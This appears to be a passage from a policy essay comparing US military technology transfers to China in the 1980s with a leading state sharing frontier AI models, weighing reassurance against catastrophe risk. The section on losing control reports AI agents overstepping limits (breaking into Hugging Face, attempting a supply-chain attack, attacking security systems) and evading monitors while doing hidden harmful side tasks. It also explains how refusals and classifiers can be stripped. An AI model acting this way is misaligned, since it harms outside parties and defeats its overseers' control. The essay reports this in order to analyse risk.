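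The Soviet Union was a large market too, but Washington halted sales of high technology there after the invasion of Afghanistan. If profit had been the main motive, Washington would have had less reason to treat the two communist countries so differently. American officials also applied their rules to China more slowly and rigidly than other suppliers did, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a study for Congress. Japan exported twice as much to China as the United States did. Washington therefore probably allowed the transfers for strategic reasons, though business interests explain much of what was transferred.

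After the Cold War, more people in Washington stopped seeing security and trade as a simple trade-off, and the United States lost much of its ability to keep military-related technology from China. Hugo Meijer draws both conclusions in *Trading with the Enemy*, a history of US export controls on China based on 199 interviews and declassified records.

### What Chinese leaders heard

The records of Brown's visit show the difference between an alliance of convenience and real trust. According to the Office of the Historian, Deng Xiaoping told Brown on 8 January 1980 that China would no longer bring up its wish to buy F-15 or F-16 fighters, but complained that the scope of technology transfer was "too narrow". Deng seems to have valued the visit more than anything Brown had offered, saying it was "of major significance" in itself because Brown was the secretary of defence.

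Zhang Aiping, who ran China's military research, thanked Brown for deciding to help develop Chinese military technology, but Brown replied that this was not American policy. When Zhang asked to see what was for sale, Brown told him that the United States had no "department store" of marked and priced items. Brown explained that some things could be sold one at a time but not together, and Zhang answered, "Then separate them," according to the Office of the Historian.

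Zhang asked about training, visiting experts and blueprints. China's army was too large to equip with expensive American weapons, and its leaders wanted to learn to make their own. American export rules were looser for finished goods than for the knowledge Zhang wanted most. In the late 1970s the Pentagon had begun to concentrate its controls on design and manufacturing know-how, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of COCOM and its lessons for today's controls.

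Chinese leaders also watched how Washington carried out its promises. Before the 1983 change, Premier Zhao Ziyang told the American commerce secretary that China did not want to be "a small 'P' within a big 'V'", meaning treated as before under a friendlier label. The queue at COCOM gave him some reason to worry, because the allies were likely to look most closely at computers, telecommunications and microelectronics, the goods China wanted most.

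American arms sales to Taiwan were a deeper problem. Geng Biao, a vice premier, warned Brown that they would be unacceptable in the long run. In August 1982 Washington agreed to limit the sales and gradually reduce them, but did not set a date for ending them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States was still selling more arms to Taiwan than to China in 1987. Washington had benign reasons to protect Taiwan, but Beijing saw the sales as interference in its own territory. Beijing could also learn more from these sales than from the avionics about what Washington might do in a conflict over the island.

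In 1981 and 1982, Beijing again called the United States a "hegemonic power" and opened talks with Moscow. Pollack (1984), in *The Lessons of Coalition Politics*, a study for the US Air Force, attributes this partly to a Chinese belief that Washington would not carry out its commitments on Taiwan and technology. The Soviet threat had also come to seem less urgent, and China wanted calm abroad while it rebuilt its economy.

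### Belief first, technology second

Most of the change in beliefs came before the transfers. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, gave Chinese leaders satellite photographs of Soviet forces. By 1980 Deng already considered the Soviet Union the main danger to peace and wanted the United States, Europe, Japan and China to unite against it.

The transfers probably built little trust by themselves, since relations held up poorly in 1981 and 1982 while Washington was loosening its controls. But they gave China something to lose, and so a reason to be careful. Pollack writes that in 1983 Beijing tried to protect the parts of the relationship it valued most, including technology, and resumed military talks. The prospect of losing such benefits can restrain a government without persuading it that its partner is benign.

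Both countries benefited from the alignment. China was less exposed to Soviet pressure and could invest in farms and factories before weapons. The United States gained a partner that kept large Soviet forces occupied along China's northern border.

Washington gave up little by making these transfers. China was buying the avionics, and the Joint Chiefs expected no serious danger for more than a decade. Reagan faced criticism from Goldwater and puzzlement from allies. An American government hostile to China would probably have accepted these drawbacks in return for the same help against Moscow.

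### The halt after June 1989

On 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, President Bush suspended arms sales to China and military visits. The order covered four projects worth more than $600 million, most of it for the F-8 fighter, but did not restrict non-military trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Halts Military Sales to China, Rejects Total Break*. Non-military trade had been worth more than $10 billion in 1987.

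Neither government wanted to end Peace Pearl. Grumman, the American contractor, sent home about 40 Chinese officers working on it but kept its own 250 employees at work. Pentagon officials pointed out that the order stopped only final deliveries, the first of which was not due until 1992, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Officers Again Work in U.S. on Arms*. In August the Pentagon sent a team to Beijing to persuade China to make its next payment by 1 September. Rowen (1989), in *Update on China FMS Suspension*, wrote that both sides wanted to continue the programmes. Bush let the officers return that autumn.

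China itself ended Peace Pearl in May 1990. It gave no public reason, but people in the defence industry told the *Los Angeles Times* that Beijing was worried about cost overruns, which one specialist said could have reached 35 to 40 per cent, or as much as $200 million, by some projections. One Asian diplomat said the Chinese jet's nose was too small for the equipment (*China Cancels U.S. Deal for Modernizing F-8 Jet*, 1990). The United States returned two unfinished aircraft to China, and Congress wrote the arms embargo into law, according to TWZ's *The U.S. Once Helped China Develop a Modern Jet Fighter*. Seven years after Weinberger's offer, no Chinese squadron had received the new avionics.

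It is hard to say whether the Tiananmen killings or the fading Soviet threat did more to end military cooperation. Gorbachev had visited Beijing in May 1989 to repair relations, and within months the Soviet position in eastern Europe had collapsed. Friedberg argues that American leaders had generally played down repression in China during the Cold War because they needed its help against Moscow. Without that need, Bush's successors had much less reason to resume arms sales, so military transfers did not outlast the Soviet threat, although ordinary trade did.

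### Whether Washington helped to build a rival

Some Americans objected from the start that China might turn this technology against them. In September 1983 Senator Jake Garn asked how Congress could know that it would not repeat its experience with the Soviet Union, which he believed had copied American missile technology. Friedberg argues more broadly that Washington significantly helped to turn China from a poor country into a manufacturing power by giving it lower tariffs, backing its entry to the World Bank and International Monetary Fund, and opening American universities to it.

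Defenders of the policy can reply that the military transfers were small and China struggled to use them. Britain had given China the technology for the Spey jet engine, but the Chinese factory never produced the engine successfully. The Office of Technology Assessment saw little evidence that imports with both civilian and military uses had mattered much to China's armed forces. It judged the direct risk to the United States to be "only moderate" at worst, though it expected the risk to grow as Chinese industry improved.

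The defenders have a better case on weapons, especially since the largest sale delivered no finished equipment, than on people and know-how. About 80,000 Chinese citizens came to study in the United States during the period Friedberg describes, most of them in science and engineering. In 1989 some 43,000 were still enrolled and 11,000 had become permanent residents, so about 26,000 had gone home. Washington couldn't take back what they had learned. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment thought China's growth depended far more on its own decisions than on American ones, and Japan and western Europe were also selling to China.

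The Joint Chiefs had foreseen some of this. Vessey's study predicted that the policy's most important effects would not appear until about the turn of the century, when many technologies together could pose serious threats to the United States. The chiefs accepted that distant risk in return for help against a Soviet threat they already faced.

### What carries over to AI

The Chinese case suggests that a leader in AI and its rival could cooperate usefully against hackers or terrorists for years without the rival learning much about the leader's restraint. To show restraint, the leader would have to give up the kind of advantage Washington kept in anti-submarine warfare.

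Zhao's complaint also applies to AI transfers. A government that announces a generous policy and then leaves applications in a queue may be less convincing than if it had promised less. An American transfer of AI might depend on other countries, as transfers under COCOM did, since allied companies make some of the machines and chips that a recipient would need. Beijing would also compare any transfer with whatever Washington was doing for Taiwan at the time.

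China's slow absorption of technology in the 1980s is a much poorer guide to what would happen with AI. The Spey factory needed skilled workers, precise tools and good materials before it could make one engine. A recipient with enough chips can run a copied model within hours, and China now has AI laboratories that can study and adapt it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws a similar contrast between the Soviet Union, whose economy made poor use of the Western technology it obtained, and today's China, whose companies build on what they get. If the American government shared frontier weights, it could not expect the decade or more of safety that the Joint Chiefs had counted on.

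Washington also kept the power to stop the transfers. Peace Pearl's avionics were to arrive in stages, with American engineers, training and parts, so Bush could suspend deliveries in a day. Chip sales still work partly this way. If Weinberger had instead given China a software file in 1983 that did the same job, China could have copied it for every aircraft able to run it, and sending 40 officers home from Grumman would not have stopped China from using it. A recipient that remembers the 1989 suspension would find a transfer that can't be revoked more convincing than another programme like Peace Pearl.

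## Weighing reassurance against added catastrophic risk

Sharing a frontier model is a more convincing signal if the leading state can't take the model back, but then it can't undo the dangers either. Sharing might make the recipient less likely to start a preventive war, and might let both states develop AI less recklessly. It would also give another government, and anyone who steals from that government, the chance to misuse the model, have an accident with it or lose control of it. Sharing could therefore make the world more dangerous even if the leading state is benign and the recipient is fully convinced of it.

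### The break-even rule

Suppose that sharing lowers the chance of war by w percentage points and raises the chance of some greater catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, by a percentage points. If the catastrophe would be k times as bad as the war, sharing does more good than harm when

a < w/k.

If sharing cuts the chance of war from 4 per cent to 3 per cent, and the catastrophe would be ten times worse than the war, the lower chance of war justifies at most 0.1 percentage points of added catastrophe risk.

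These inputs are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Fall in the chance of war | Most that sharing may add if the catastrophe is 3 times worse | 10 times worse | 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.033 points | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
| 1 point | 0.33 points | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 2 points | 0.67 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |

Two advisers who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about k. An adviser who counts only people alive today might call human extinction ten times worse than a nuclear war, while one who also counts the generations that would never be born might call it thousands of times worse.

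Sharing may also prevent catastrophes, because states that fear each other less may take more care, so even a very large k may not rule it out. If sharing cuts the chance of a catastrophe from rushed development by r, the limit becomes w/k + r. With r at 0.2, the limit in the main example rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If k is 1,000, the war term, w/k, adds only 0.001 to the limit, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether sharing prevents more catastrophes than it causes.

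The leader should also use the probability-weighted average of its estimates for a, not the most likely one. Suppose its analysts see a 90 per cent chance that sharing adds 0.02 points of catastrophe risk and a 10 per cent chance that it adds a full point. The average is 0.118, which is over the limit of 0.1, even though the analysts think the gift is probably safe.

### What a recipient would gain today

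On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a single file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found a way to gain complete control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. These are OpenAI's own results, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to delay a product and restrict who can use it.

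Britain's AISI tests such skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A recipient government might do better than the testers, since AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when they can use more computing power.

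A recipient with Astra's weights could repair its networks far faster, which would give a hostile leader less to gain from attacking them, but the recipient could also use the weights to attack almost anyone else.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as having reached CB-1. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on a related model, describes a model at CB-2 as one that lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise such a weapon requires. Anthropic concluded that none of the three models reaches CB-2.

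A rival government already employs chemists and biologists, so CB-1 help adds little to what it can do, but much more to what a terrorist could do with a stolen copy of the model. The government would gain most from a model at or near CB-2, and the leading models may be getting close. Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than its earlier judgements, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

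### When developers lose control of their own agents

A careful recipient could still have an accident, as even the most experienced developers have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the break-in and Astra's cyber skills as signs of growing risk.

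AISI had a similar problem later that month. In 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges, it found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. The agent created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI knows of no real harm, and it is unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 cases.

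The evidence conflicts on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI found that, in its own simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A recipient that relied on either test alone would misjudge how Astra generally behaves.

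These incidents are also evidence of risk from the leader's own AI. If OpenAI and AISI can lose control of agents during a test, some of the danger exists whether or not the leader shares. The break-even rule includes only the risk the recipient would add.

### Safeguards that stay behind

A developer safeguards a model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests, a tendency stored in the weights, and partly with separate software. Classifiers screen users' requests and the model's actions, while monitors check its reasoning and stop suspicious work.

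Classifiers and monitors are separate software and are not part of a model's weights. AISI switched off the models' cyber classifiers for its July tests to measure what the models could do without them. A leader could send this software along with the model, but the recipient could switch it off just as easily.

The recipient can also remove the trained refusals by training the model further on dangerous requests paired with helpful answers, a process known as fine-tuning. This takes far less computing than the original training, and the model keeps nearly all the knowledge that makes it useful. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, but that figure is for the model before any such retraining.

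The leader might instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method worked well on open-weight protein models, without removing much else, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A government with the missing data could put the knowledge back.

A benign recipient has its own reasons to keep the safeguards, since it doesn't want an accident either, but if it were short of chips it would be tempted to monitor less. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 secretly completed a harmful side task 49 per cent of the time when the monitor could not read its reasoning. Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors even when they can read its reasoning, although OpenAI saw this mainly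 when it instructed the model to do so.

The leader can reduce the danger of accidents by teaching a willing recipient how to contain and monitor the model, but it can't do much about deliberate misuse.

### Theft from the recipient

Each additional holder of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. To secure Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated the systems that run it and monitored everything its agents did. A rival that received a model would have to protect its copy about as well, and the leading state could hardly inspect the rival's security without learning a great deal about the rival's laboratories.

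Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the model from the leader and a 10 per cent chance of stealing it from the recipient. If the two risks are independent, sharing raises the annual chance of at least one theft from 5 per cent to 14.5 per cent. If one theft in a hundred would lead to a catastrophe, sharing adds 0.095 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the first year. That alone nearly reaches the limit of 0.1.

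If the recipient guards its copy as well as the leader does, the added risk falls to about 0.05 points. If the recipient's security is no better than before and three years pass, the added risk grows to 0.23 points. The leader should stop counting this risk once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI recently estimated that this takes four to seven months for cyber skills, but it may take longer for a model like Astra.

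### Whether sharing slows a race

Sharing might also change how carefully both states develop their next models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so careful teams are slower. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose.

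A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

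| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead, but one that doesn't know may feel safe enough to take care. In the last row, however, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a team a lot, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

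A transfer reveals capability and also narrows the gap between the teams. When everyone's capability is known, the winner's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.8 and enmity is 1, the safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If sharing halves the gap and changes nothing else, the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. If it also halves enmity, the chance returns to 20 per cent.

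Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity, but they do not calculate how it would affect the capability gap. By their formula, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. Sharing that did not reassure the rival would therefore make the race more dangerous.

Later models also suggest that the size of the capability gap matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the states turn out to be close together or far apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if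 it catches up. A transfer could let it catch up.

All these models leave out preventive war. A wide gap may make the leader more careful and still frighten the recipient into attacking.

### A pact to share some discoveries

A leading state could try to avoid a closer race by asking for something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 paper by GovAI's Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state gives up a dangerous line of research.

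Both states in the model can do research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI, which brings it a lasting benefit and the other a lasting loss. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the pact ends and they race.

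The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying untested ideas.

Whether the pact holds depends on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth:

- If they are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race. A laggard that is far behind either accepts the pact or gives up without one.
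- If they are worth a moderate amount and the stakes of reaching transformative AI are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Discoveries must also come often, and any one of them must be unlikely to lead to transformative AI.
- If they are worth a great deal, both states race whatever the gap.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because the leader will probably win anyway. When they reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the pact doesn't hold at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share to avoid one.

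Paying the laggard money not to race often fails where sharing discoveries would work. The leader's advantage grows while the laggard does no research, so the leader can eventually stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. When the leader shares discoveries, the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing stays credible.

The pact can also hold when one side can keep secrets. If the laggard can do hidden research, it may still comply when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be harmful enough. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will hand over one every few periods. Each version works only under some conditions, and Stafford and Trager do not consider both kinds of secrecy together.

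Their real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. These states had objected to the first American and Soviet draft because it gave them nothing in exchange. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is mixed. Several researchers have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Alliances also explain part of the treaty's success, since many countries could rely on American or Soviet protection.

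The pact is better suited to preventing accidents than to reassuring a rival that fears domination. The laggard has to let the leader reach transformative AI first. The model ends there, with a fixed loss for the laggard, and leaves out what the leader would do next. It also assumes that each state knows the other's aims from the start. The pact would therefore appeal most to a recipient that already expects to survive the leader's victory. Another assumption is that shared technology causes no new accidents because the leader has already tested it. That is plausible for an old safety method, but not for frontier weights whose safeguards the recipient can remove.

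### Balance and the number of holders

People who favour sharing argue that a balance of power protects both states. A recipient that can defend itself has less reason to strike first, and the leading state has less reason to attack if it can't win easily. The balance would also protect third countries from domination by one state, or by the few people who controlled its AI. Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence would also give those people unprecedented power at home, perhaps enough to end democracy in the United States. A strong rival could limit their power over other countries but not over their own citizens.

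Balance might also make nuclear accidents less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state that is losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, as the Soviet "dead hand" system could partly do. A state that felt less vulnerable would be less tempted to hand over that decision.

Opponents reply that every holder of the capability is another possible source of catastrophe. If each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one holder does so is about 2 per cent with two holders and almost 5 per cent with five. Deterrence doesn't help against an accident, a thief or an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

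Deterrence may also fail between the states. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them design new biological weapons. Two equal states might then be more nervous than a strong one and a weak one, since each could gain by striking first. The case for balance is therefore stronger for capabilities that mostly help defenders.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, and that developers are most likely to lose control of superintelligence when progress is that rapid. If they are right, sharing is most dangerous in the same conditions that make reassurance most valuable. A leader that revises w upwards because it expects rapid progress should revise a upwards too.

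They would prefer both states to agree not to build superintelligence, with inspections to check. In their view, each state would rather show restraint than race, as long as it believes the other will do the same. If such an agreement is possible, the leader should compare sharing with it as well as with doing nothing. An agreement that cut the chance of war by the same amount without giving anyone else the model weights would be better.

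### What to share

The leader also has a choice of gifts, and some of them add very little danger.

Sharing medical models provides little reassurance because a hostile leader could make little use of them against the recipient. They are fairly safe to share if they can't help design toxins or viruses.

Sharing tools for checking agreements may offer more reassurance. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge that work on verification and shared safety protocols may suit rivals particularly well. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. Other safety research is riskier to share. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons can reveal secrets about those weapons, and some methods that make a model better behaved also make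 it more capable.

A list of software repairs protects the recipient without giving it a means of attack, although a hostile leading state can leave flaws off the list. A model that finds flaws only in power-grid equipment would be more convincing but also more dangerous. General frontier weights address many more of the recipient's fears, but they add the biological risks and the danger of uncontrolled agents. Training know-how stays useful longest. It is less useful than finished weights to a terrorist who has no chips for a training run, but it could help the recipient become a full competitor at the frontier.

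The next table illustrates these judgements with invented numbers. The net gain is the fall in the chance of war minus k times the added catastrophe risk, all in percentage points.

| Gift | Fall in the chance of war | Added catastrophe risk | Net gain if k = 10 | Net gain if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical models | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Software repairs | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
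| Verification tools | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Flaw-finding model for power grids | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| General frontier weights | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| Training know-how | 1.50 | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.60 |

If a catastrophe is ten times worse than a war, the power-grid model ranks first, and general weights and know-how do more harm than good. If it is only three times worse, know-how ranks first. The small gifts do some good in both cases. Each gain in the table depends on the recipient believing the gift is sincere, so a hidden backdoor or an insulting remark from a minister could eliminate the gain without reducing the risk.

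The power-grid model's lead in the middle case depends on whether it stays narrow. If the recipient could easily retrain it to attack hospitals and banks, the added risk might double to 0.06 points, and the net gain at k = 10 would fall from 0.20 to −0.10. The leader can partly check this before sending anything by giving its own engineers the weights and a few months to try to turn the model into a general weapon.
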